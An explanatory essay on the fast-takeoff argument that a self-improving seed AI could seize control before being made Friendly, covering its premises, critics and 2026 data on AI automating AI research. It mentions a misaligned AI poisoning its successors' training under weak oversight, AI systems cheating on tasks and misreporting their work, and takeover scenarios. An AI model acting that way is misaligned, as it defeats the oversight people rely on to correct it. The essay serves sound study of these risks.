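# Could a Seed AI Take Over the World Before It Is Made Friendly? The Fast-Takeoff Argument and Its Critics

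## The question, its terms and the argument in five premises

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence built to improve its own design, including the parts that do the improving. Some researchers worry that such a system could go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and gain control of the world, before anyone had made sure that its goals were good for people. Writers on the subject call this rise in ability the takeoff, and the best-known form of the worry is the fast-takeoff argument. Nobody has observed such a takeoff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level that would start one, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

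The argument is an objection to the plan of building a self-improving machine first, seeing how it behaves, and making it safe afterwards, much as engineers release a product and then fix the faults that users find. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, includes the question "Can we add friendliness to any artificial intelligence design?" The objection is that the machine might be beyond anyone's power to correct before it is made safe. The argument does not oppose seed AI as such, and Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to spread the argument, wanted somebody to build one.

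### The terms

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI* that he had invented the term "seed AI". He meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both its code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules). For example, a program that searches for faster algorithms could find a faster version of its own search procedure, install it, and use it to look for the next improvement. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Seed AI* adds that the system does this without human intervention and may start with very little intelligence.

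Recursive self-improvement is a wider notion than seed AI in the 1999 sense, which would have to do all the work itself. It means that an AI helps to produce a better AI, which is then better at producing the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. One example is an AI company that has its current model write some of the training code for the next one. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so recursive self-improvement in this sense is already happening.

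Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly", with a capital F, for AI systems that make real plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. A Friendly AI in charge of a city's traffic would send cars whichever way causes the fewest accidents, and it would still benefit people if it later came to control far more than traffic. In a standard example of an unFriendly AI from the same text, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, exterminating humanity along the way. That AI is unFriendly even though it bears nobody any malice, because the term describes conduct, not feelings.

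The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to clearly surpassing them. For example, it might start when a laboratory has a system that matches a competent engineer and end when no team of engineers anywhere can match that system's successor.

"Intelligence explosion" is a related term with more than one definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) meant a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They call it software-driven when it comes only from better algorithms, data and code, not from better or more plentiful chips. In some mathematical models, capability rises to infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since something would stop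 the real process first.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

The idea of machines designing better machines is older than the term "seed AI". I. J. Good (1959), a British statistician, told an audience at IBM that a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He said the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

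Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good put the idea into the form that almost everyone quotes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The essay's opening sentence fits oddly with its later use as a warning: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Quotations of the passage about the explosion often leave out its ending, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Good called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile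 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good therefore described the loop and the condition about control, but not a single machine that outruns everything else. Yudkowsky added that idea. In 1999 he was "certainly" not worried that a seed AI would become humanity's nemesis, but by June 2001 he had worked out in detail what could go wrong. *Creating Friendly AI* takes as its "default" scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and reaches nanotechnology as quickly as physics allows. That AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky thought this power was unavoidable because self-improvement could go so fast. An AI might hold it without acting like a dictator, but that would depend on the AI's goals, so he told designers to plan on having no second chance.

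### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI can improve itself with little human help.
2. The loop accelerates, each improvement making the next one come sooner or count for more, and it does so for long enough to carry the system far past human ability.
3. The gains stay with one system, or with the one project that runs it, instead of spreading to everybody else.
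4. Such a lead can be turned into control of the world. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage.)
5. Unless its makers have made it Friendly beforehand, the system would use that power against human interests, and nobody could correct it in time.

If all five premises hold, the plan to build the AI first and fix it later fails, and its makers have to settle its goals before it can improve itself without limit. This is the friendly-first claim.

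Each premise can hold while the next one fails. A program that improves its own code once and then cannot improve it further satisfies the first premise but not the second. AI research might accelerate enormously while all laboratories kept pace with one another, which would satisfy the second premise but not the third. And the most capable system on Earth might still depend on power stations, factories and staff that other people control, which would cast doubt on the fourth.

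The fifth premise combines two claims. The first is that a system nobody has made Friendly will, by default, end up working against people. The second is that people won't correct its goals in time. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, on the grounds that bad goals would show early, while the system was still weak enough to fix. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, gave a reason to think that the chance to fix them ends. In his default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does so. Once it becomes clever enough to change itself without any risk of altering its values, they are frozen permanently, whatever they are.

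Refuting one premise defeats this argument, but it does not show that AI is safe. A world with many unFriendly systems and none in sole control might be a very bad place to live, for reasons that have little to do with premise 3. A person can also think it unlikely that all five premises are true and still want the makers of a seed AI to work on its goals early, because the effort is small compared with what is at stake.

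### How fast is "fast"?

Writers have used "fast" to mean anything from minutes to a couple of years. In 2001 Yudkowsky contrasted a slow takeoff of "months or years" with a hard one of "weeks or hours". The second figure comes from a list of cautious assumptions for designers, so it is partly a safety margin, but he also wrote that he thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

By 2008 Yudkowsky's argument no longer required so fast a takeoff. One lasting two years, he wrote, "will still carry the weight of the argument". He compared spans of time by the number of steps a two-gigahertz processor can take one after another: about 10<sup>15</sup> in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. On that scale everything between a week and a century is a narrow band, and he expected a takeoff, if it happened at all, to be one that people would regard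 as fast.

Many later writers adopted the scale of takeoff speeds in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, a fast takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. On this scale, Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff is only moderate, and his "weeks" fall between fast and moderate.

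Recent versions mostly give a timescale of months to a few years. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, puts about one year between the full automation of coding and AI vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task, according to the sceptical post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*. The post also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's wording of an extreme version, "months or weeks or days". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes decades of scientific and technological development compressed into years or months. Chan and colleagues describe years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

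These figures measure two different things. Bostrom and *AI 2027* estimate how long it would take to get from one level of ability to another, though they start from different levels. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by the rate of progress. Three years of ordinary progress in six months would count, whether or not any system surpassed human ability in every field. A forecaster can therefore expect an intelligence explosion in their sense without expecting Bostrom's fast takeoff.

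The argument requires only that a takeoff finish before outsiders can notice it, agree on a response and carry it out, which is a looser condition than any of these numbers. A company can withdraw a product in an afternoon, but Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Even a two-year takeoff could therefore be over before a government that had prepared nothing was able to respond.

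### Speed, suddenness and locality

People who argue about takeoff often treat its speed, suddenness and locality as one property. Speed is how much progress happens in a given time. Suddenness is how large the step from one system to the next looks to the rest of the world. Locality is the degree to which the gains stay in one place.

Progress could be fast without being sudden or giving anyone a lead. This would happen if every leading laboratory published its methods and AI research ran at ten times its old pace, with a slightly better model each week. No single release would surprise anyone, but the change over a year would be dizzying.

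Suddenness can come without the other two. Suppose no design works well for twenty years, then one published idea takes everyone's systems from useless to competent in a single step, and the next advance takes another twenty years. The change would be sudden, but the average pace would be slow and everyone would benefit.

If a secretive state project improved in small steps over thirty years and shared none of them, its progress would be local but neither fast nor sudden, and it could still end up far ahead.

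A takeoff can also combine these features. In 1959 Good forecast a transition that was fast and sudden but not local. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He proposed simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which he said would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

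The same distinction matters in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post. The economist Robin Hanson objected that if an AI became visible one year into a two-year takeoff, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply was that the takeoff in question was local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. So the argument can still work with a fairly slow takeoff if it is local and hidden, but a very fast takeoff that everybody shares would make premise 3 false.

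Ord ties a separate danger to each property. Faster progress would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. Larger jumps from one release to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. A wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Speed can also increase locality. Suppose a rival is three months behind at today's pace. If both move ten times faster along the same path and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to thirty months of today's progress. But the delay need not stay the same, and Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities or technology could help to preserve checks on power.

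### Defenders and critics

Yudkowsky and Bostrom are the argument's main defenders, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then both at MIRI, set out a version of it for academic readers. Hanson is its best-known critic. MIRI published his exchange with Yudkowsky as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), "foom" being their word for a sudden local takeoff. J. Storrs Hall was another early sceptic, in *Self-Improving AI* (2007). *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* is a later reply to Bostrom. In a 2026 paper, Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, take seriously both an intelligence explosion and the accompanying loss of human control, without committing to the whole argument. Ord is also hard to place, because he regards recursive self-improvement as potentially extremely dangerous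 but doubts some of the mathematics behind its most explosive forms.

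## What counts as an AI improving itself

The first premise is that an AI can improve itself with little human help. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "improve itself" means, and people use the phrase loosely. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* points out that writers often treat "self-improving" as "magic words" that explain everything.

"Self-improvement" can mean at least three things, which a chess program can illustrate. The program can learn new content, such as the best reply to an unusual opening, which helps in one kind of game. It can improve a tool it uses, for instance by reorganising its store of past games so that it finds positions faster, which helps a little in every game. Or it can improve the process that makes its improvements, which here is its method of working out from a lost game what to change. The program then improves more from each later loss, and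 the fast-takeoff argument depends on changes of this third kind.

In 2008 Yudkowsky drew a finer distinction, with five levels. The lowest is an actual problem, such as building a bridge. The second is knowledge, such as how gravity works, and the third is metaknowledge, or how to find things out, as in science. The fourth is the algorithms that do the thinking, which in people are the brain's circuits. The fifth is whatever built those algorithms, which for people was natural selection. Humans have made enormous progress on the lower three levels but have left their brains as they were.

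An AI might improve itself by solving what looks like an ordinary programming problem. Suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI itself uses the old one. If it finds a better algorithm and installs it, it will think differently. Yudkowsky called this recursion and expected it to break with all earlier history. Hanson replied that anything new can be described as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar, depending on which features one picks out, and that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new ways to grow.

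### Three loops that ran down

Yudkowsky also worked through cases that seem to count against him, in which a loop of improvement existed and came to little.

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for the machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Programmers can write an optimising compiler in the language it compiles, then run it on its own source code to get a faster compiler. If they run the faster compiler on the same source code, they get the same compiler again, with no further gain in speed, because an optimising compiler may change only how quickly a program runs, not what it does.

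Yudkowsky himself raised an objection to this. A compiler might not have time to try every optimisation it knows, so a faster version would try more of them in the same time and gain something from a second round. He supposed a first gain of 20%, with each later round adding a fifth as much as the one before. The second round then adds 4 percentage points and the third 0.8, and the total never passes 25%, since 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25. Nuclear chain reactions follow the same arithmetic. A reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons, and grows if it leads to 1.0006. The compiler's equivalent figure is 0.2. It can work through its list of optimisations faster, but it cannot add to the list.

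EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, went further. Lenat tried it on problems ranging from circuit design to a war game called Traveller, at which it became champion without having played a human before. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look for good ideas, and some of its heuristics were about heuristics. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to looking at cases close to the extremes. The rules for changing rules could even change themselves. In designing the program, Lenat put most of his thought into finding a notation in which a changed rule would usually still work.

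Even so, EURISKO stopped improving. Its rules produced some better rules, and those produced a few more, but then the improvements ended, even though Lenat pruned the rules himself. Yudkowsky thought the program lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search. EURISKO made its changes blindly or by simple procedures. Lenat's own theory led him to Cyc, a project to give a machine its knowledge of the world piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's time, because a mind needs whatever produces such pieces. Outsiders have had trouble judging which of them was right. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a post by a would-be imitator, complains that Lenat had never released the source code despite requests, and that his introductory paper leaves a programmer guessing even at the main loop. That makes it hard to tell how much of the success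 came from the program and how much from Lenat's pruning.

Hanson suggested the third case. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted a team to build tools, use them to build better tools, and keep repeating the process. If improvement compounds, his group might have been expected to leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky answered that it didn't because people still had to do most of the work in their heads. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing comes from using a typewriter, the 20% gain he expected from a word processor shrinks to 2%. His group also depended on outsiders for nearly all the technology it used. If a team makes 1% of the progress it relies on and becomes 50% better at making it, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent.

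Hanson thought this estimate was too low. He doubted that an office worker with a modern computer was only 10% more productive than one with the equipment of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the part of the gain that people could put back into making better tools. He wrote that there might have been "a situation on our hands" if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

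The AI systems of 2026 have at least some of what was missing in each case. They can suggest changes that nobody listed in advance. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts do, which is a narrow form of the insight that EURISKO lacked. They also do some of the thinking that the user of a computer mouse has to do. Whether that is enough to keep a loop of self-improvement going is a question for the second premise. The first premise faces a more basic difficulty, because today's AI systems do not improve in the way Yudkowsky had in mind when he described a seed AI.

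### Editing source code and training a successor

In the 2001 account, a seed AI rewrites its own source code, so each round of improvement takes only as long as the AI needs to work out the changes.

A large language model's abilities lie in its parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted little by little. El Louadi (2025) notes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people mostly cannot interpret what any one of these numbers contributes. Since nobody writes down how the model should think, its file contains no written instructions for thinking that it could revise.

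A model can help with the work around training. People at the company decide what they want from the next model. The current model writes much of the code, runs experiments and compares the results. It also produces training data, for instance by attempting math or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and later training can use the results of those attempts. Then the company trains the successor and puts it to work on the next round. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can currently take three months or more, though developers can also keep improving a model after its main run ends.

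So this loop is much slower than the one Yudkowsky described, and each cycle needs a data centre. The AI doing the work also produces a successor rather than improving itself. The successor's goals come from its own training, so to pass on bad goals deliberately, an AI would have to interfere with that training. Chan and colleagues think a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could do this if oversight is weak. They call this "poisoning" its successors.

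El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, says this is not self-improvement in the sense the argument needs. He finds no system that has kept improving itself in an open-ended way without people. By his account, experiments that attempted this made modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human teams developed the main advances of 2023 to 2025, such as models that can take in much longer texts and models that look up documents before they answer. Even when a system learns by playing against itself or by simulated evolution, people decide what it may vary and what counts as success. He therefore regards all this as ordinary optimisation, some way from the redesign that Good described.

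His point about who sets the objectives is a good one, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He presents a smooth line of falling error rates as a sign that no AI has begun to drive its own progress. But he calculated that line from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law (a formula that predicts error from the amount of computing), so it would have been smooth whatever the AI systems were contributing. His evidence also stops in November 2025, before companies published most of their figures on the matter.

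Someone who answers yes can argue that the form of the improvement hardly matters to the fast-takeoff argument. If AI does nearly all the work of making a better AI, and the better AI does the next round faster, the improvement could be a rewritten line of code or a new set of parameters. Chan and colleagues grant that technologies have long helped to improve themselves, as when better chips run better tools for designing chips, but they say the share of the work AI could take over may be new. A human objective doesn't have to interrupt the loop either, because a company could set the goal "make the next model better at AI research" once and keep it for ten generations.

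On this view, which seems the better one, successor training can satisfy the first premise, depending on how much of the work people still do. That also explains why informed people disagree about whether AI is already improving itself. In Ord's broad sense of recursive self-improvement, it is. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the stricter sense used by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which requires a model to build its successor with full autonomy. Nobody is known to have achieved that. Der Spiegel (2026) quoted Anthropic in the summer as saying that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

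### How much of the work AI did in 2026

Most of the available numbers come from Anthropic, and the simplest is the share of its code that AI writes. By the company's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, that share rose from a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes a report in which the company said that code submissions per engineer had risen about fivefold in six months, and warned that more code is not necessarily better code. Human review of code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

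In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
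| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area that the company measured had reached AL5. Mint reports that the share Claude led was under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues give a figure of 1% for March.

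The method calls for some caution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic's models were therefore grading their own contribution, and might be biased in their own favour. They might also treat the written record of a task as complete when an engineer had settled the hard part in an unrecorded conversation. Lists of research tasks are also at an early stage. Epoch AI based its own list of more than sixty on reading and brainstorming, and asked readers to report any tasks that it had described wrongly or missed.

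Knowing how much of the work AI does also doesn't tell us which parts it does. Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure, and research. AI has become very good at some well-specified jobs. In one test, a system has to reproduce a published paper's results from the materials behind it. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic put the success rate at roughly 20% in 2024 and said that AI systems had saturated the test fifteen months later. But the test doesn't cover choosing the research question or finding a way to answer it, because researchers had already done both.

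How agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, spend their time is perhaps more telling than any percentage of tasks. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any moment in August, according to Mint. Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports company figures showing that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give them instructions, a decision or an approval. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An engineer quoted by NDTV felt surrounded by "an army of Claudes", all needing attention. The agents do a great deal of work, but still with considerable human help.

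Other companies have published less that anyone could measure. In statements that Chan and colleagues quote, OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says that almost all work involving code or technical design does. A company at AL2 could truthfully say the same, and so could one at AL4. Chan and colleagues also describe what AI can and cannot yet do. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, where in 2023 they managed tasks of a few seconds. One automated pipeline thought up research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, which is an easier test than the conference itself. On the other side, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can solve, and AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or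 misreport what they have done. OpenAI's published target for an AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The most independent look inside a company came in November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to the Indian Express, METR found that people remained in control of the research and used AI largely as an assistant, though it saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with much of this. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions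 to model training on its own.

Readers have to take a good part of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Still, METR had already shown that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and judged Anthropic's staff survey to be weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

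The blogger thezvi drew a much more dramatic conclusion from the November findings, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation rests mostly on METR's estimate that AI had helped to roughly double Anthropic's pace of progress, but a laboratory could double its pace without autonomous AI, using assistants that never choose a research question. The finding about assistants matters more for the first premise, and it means that the premise was not yet true of the best-documented company in late 2026. The rise from about 1% to 26% suggests that this could change quickly. It is weaker evidence about the last and hardest part of the work, which may well go more slowly than the first quarter of it did.

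### What full automation would add

Going from 90% automation to 100% could make more difference than any earlier step. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process can only help so much, because the other parts still take as long as before. Suppose that people do 10% of the work on a new model, measured by the time it takes, and that AI cuts the time for the other 90% to nothing. The project then goes ten times as fast and can go no faster, however clever the AI becomes. If people do 1%, the limit is a hundred times as fast. If they do none, human labour no longer limits the speed, but the work may still have to wait for other things, such as experiments and training runs.

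Full automation would also change how the research workforce grows. As long as agents wait for human instructions, doubling the number of agents leaves more of them waiting for the same few people. Once they need no instructions, any improvement that makes AI cheaper to run directly adds researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer would already have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much.

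The Decoder summarises Anthropic's scenarios for the future. In one, people still decide the direction, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path. In another, AI systems improve themselves fully. The first scenario would already transform the industry, but someone in the company would still have to choose each new direction, and could choose to stop.

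The difference is less sharp than this suggests. The premise allows a little human help, and in May METR complained, among other things, that Anthropic's argument had overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before it was fully automated. People can also stay in the loop without having much influence on it. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults. A reviewer who has to approve a thousand changes a day in code she no longer understands still slows the loop down, but she is unlikely to notice a serious fault.

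## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Even if AI systems did all the work of AI research, progress would not have to accelerate. A better AI is a better researcher, but the easy faults in its design have already been fixed, so the next improvement may be harder to find. The second premise holds only if the gain in research ability outweighs the rise in difficulty, and keeps doing so until the system is far more capable than people. If difficulty rises faster than ability, self-improvement will slow down even without other obstacles. Slow training runs and a shortage of chips could also hold it back.

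Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to improve how it thinks, then has more or better thinking to put into the next round. He borrowed the symbol k from physics, where it is the number of further neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction leads to, and sketched three outcomes.

If k is below 1, each round of improvement yields less than the last, and progress stalls. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but even a million copies of it would achieve little because the easy discoveries would already have been made. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that no single system dominates, which is roughly how Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view. If k is far above 1, one system makes large gains by rewriting its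 software or renting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the condition for sustained growth the "proportionality thesis": if a designer's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of the systems it can design rises by the same amount. Nobody had measured whether this held for any machine.

### Evidence from the evolution of the brain

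Yudkowsky had no self-improving AI to study in 2013, so he looked at natural selection, the one process that had certainly raised intelligence greatly. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If each advance had made the next one ten times as hard, the second stretch should have taken far longer than the first.

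Yudkowsky also argued from the size of the brain. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses some 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the most successful animals would be those that shrank their brains and used the saved energy elsewhere, such as in their immune systems. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concluded that better circuitry had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. And since a fourfold increase was enough to get from chimpanzee to human intelligence, he rejected models in which every step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

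Selection on brains may have grown stronger over time, so that increasing selection pressure produced only steady progress. Yudkowsky answered this objection with standard genetics. A mutation with an advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. One with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and needs about 18,000. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk that much, the brain would almost have stopped evolving.

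He acknowledged that this gives little basis for numerical estimates. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so the benefits of a bigger brain may have levelled off. If our ancestors preferred clever mates, a slight mental advantage could have led to disproportionately more offspring, a reward that an AI working on a technical problem would not get. The improvements that were easy for natural selection might also be hard for engineers, or the reverse.

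The main weakness is that the fossils are evidence only against a steep fall in returns. A mild fall would leave much the same fossils and can still make a loop of self-improvement fade.

### Recalcitrance, and ideas that get harder to find

Bostrom's equation, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces, sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. For those intervals to shorten, recalcitrance must fall or effort must rise faster than intelligence.

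In one of Bostrom's examples, where recalcitrance is constant, the system's intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his description of the equations as "intended for illustration only" and his warning that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

The values in the fraction have to be estimated separately. A commentary in *Superintelligence 6* called Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak because it relied on a possible overhang, a stock of spare computing power or written text that a new system could exploit at once. A system can use up an overhang only once, and the commentary argued that existing AI had probably already done so. The argument then depends on an enormous rise in optimisation power as the system takes over its own improvement, but that rise is what had to be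 shown.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, built the fullest objection on this gap. He argues that "undersupported growth assumptions" lie behind the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplied the missing support. In the working paper, Thorstad (2022) had called the same assumptions "scientifically implausible". The later wording is weaker and easier to defend, because an assumption that nobody has yet adequately supported may still be likely.

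A forum *Summary* of the paper lists five reasons for doubt. The first is that exponential or faster growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim, so the burden of proof is on those who predict it. Until they offer many excellent reasons, people should give the hypothesis very little credence. Another reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Spending on drug and agricultural research has brought rapidly diminishing returns, and there is no obvious reason why AI research would be different. Even a small decline matters because it compounds. If each round of self-improvement made research just 5% less productive, then after 50 rounds the same effort would achieve 8% of what it did at the start.

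Computer chips are the standard example. Their capacity doubled about every two years under Moore's law, but keeping up that pace from 1971 to 2014 took much more labour and capital. By one leading estimate, research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period.

Defenders can use the same figures. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose about eighteenfold, or a little more than four doublings, so capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips had been doing the research, so that doubling capacity doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up despite the fall in productivity. This comparison somewhat overstates the defenders' case because, as Chan and colleagues point out, such figures count spending on equipment as well as people, and a loop that adds only researchers would get a lower return.

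Yudkowsky had a different reply to arguments from past research. He pointed out that all of it was done by people whose brains stayed the same. A laboratory that wanted more thinking could only hire more people, which he considered the least valuable way to increase it, since no number of chimpanzees can match one human. An AI could use its gains to think faster or to improve its design.

He also distrusted arguments from what usually happens, because their conclusions depend on which past cases people choose for comparison. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the one from farming, and an online critic chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which has come true. On the demand for prolonged growth, Ord notes that a law of explosive growth can cover a very wide range of capabilities even if it holds for only a short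 time.

Thorstad's objection seems right about the arguments he was answering. Bostrom's fraction and Chalmers's thesis describe what explosive growth would require, but neither man measured whether AI research meets that requirement. The objection does not show that returns are too low for explosive growth, however, because ideas can get much harder to find while progress accelerates, as long as the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

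### The equation behind current models

Economists have an equation for that contest. Most current models of automated AI research start from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of a technology and L the amount of research labour. Then

rate of change of *A* = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The other two Greek letters carry the argument.

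The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. Two teams that work at the same time will sometimes try the same thing, and some work cannot start until other work is finished. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double their output, but at 0.6 it raises output by only about 50%. In Jones's theory, λ cannot exceed 1.

The exponent β (beta) describes ideas running out. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

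growth rate of *A* = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

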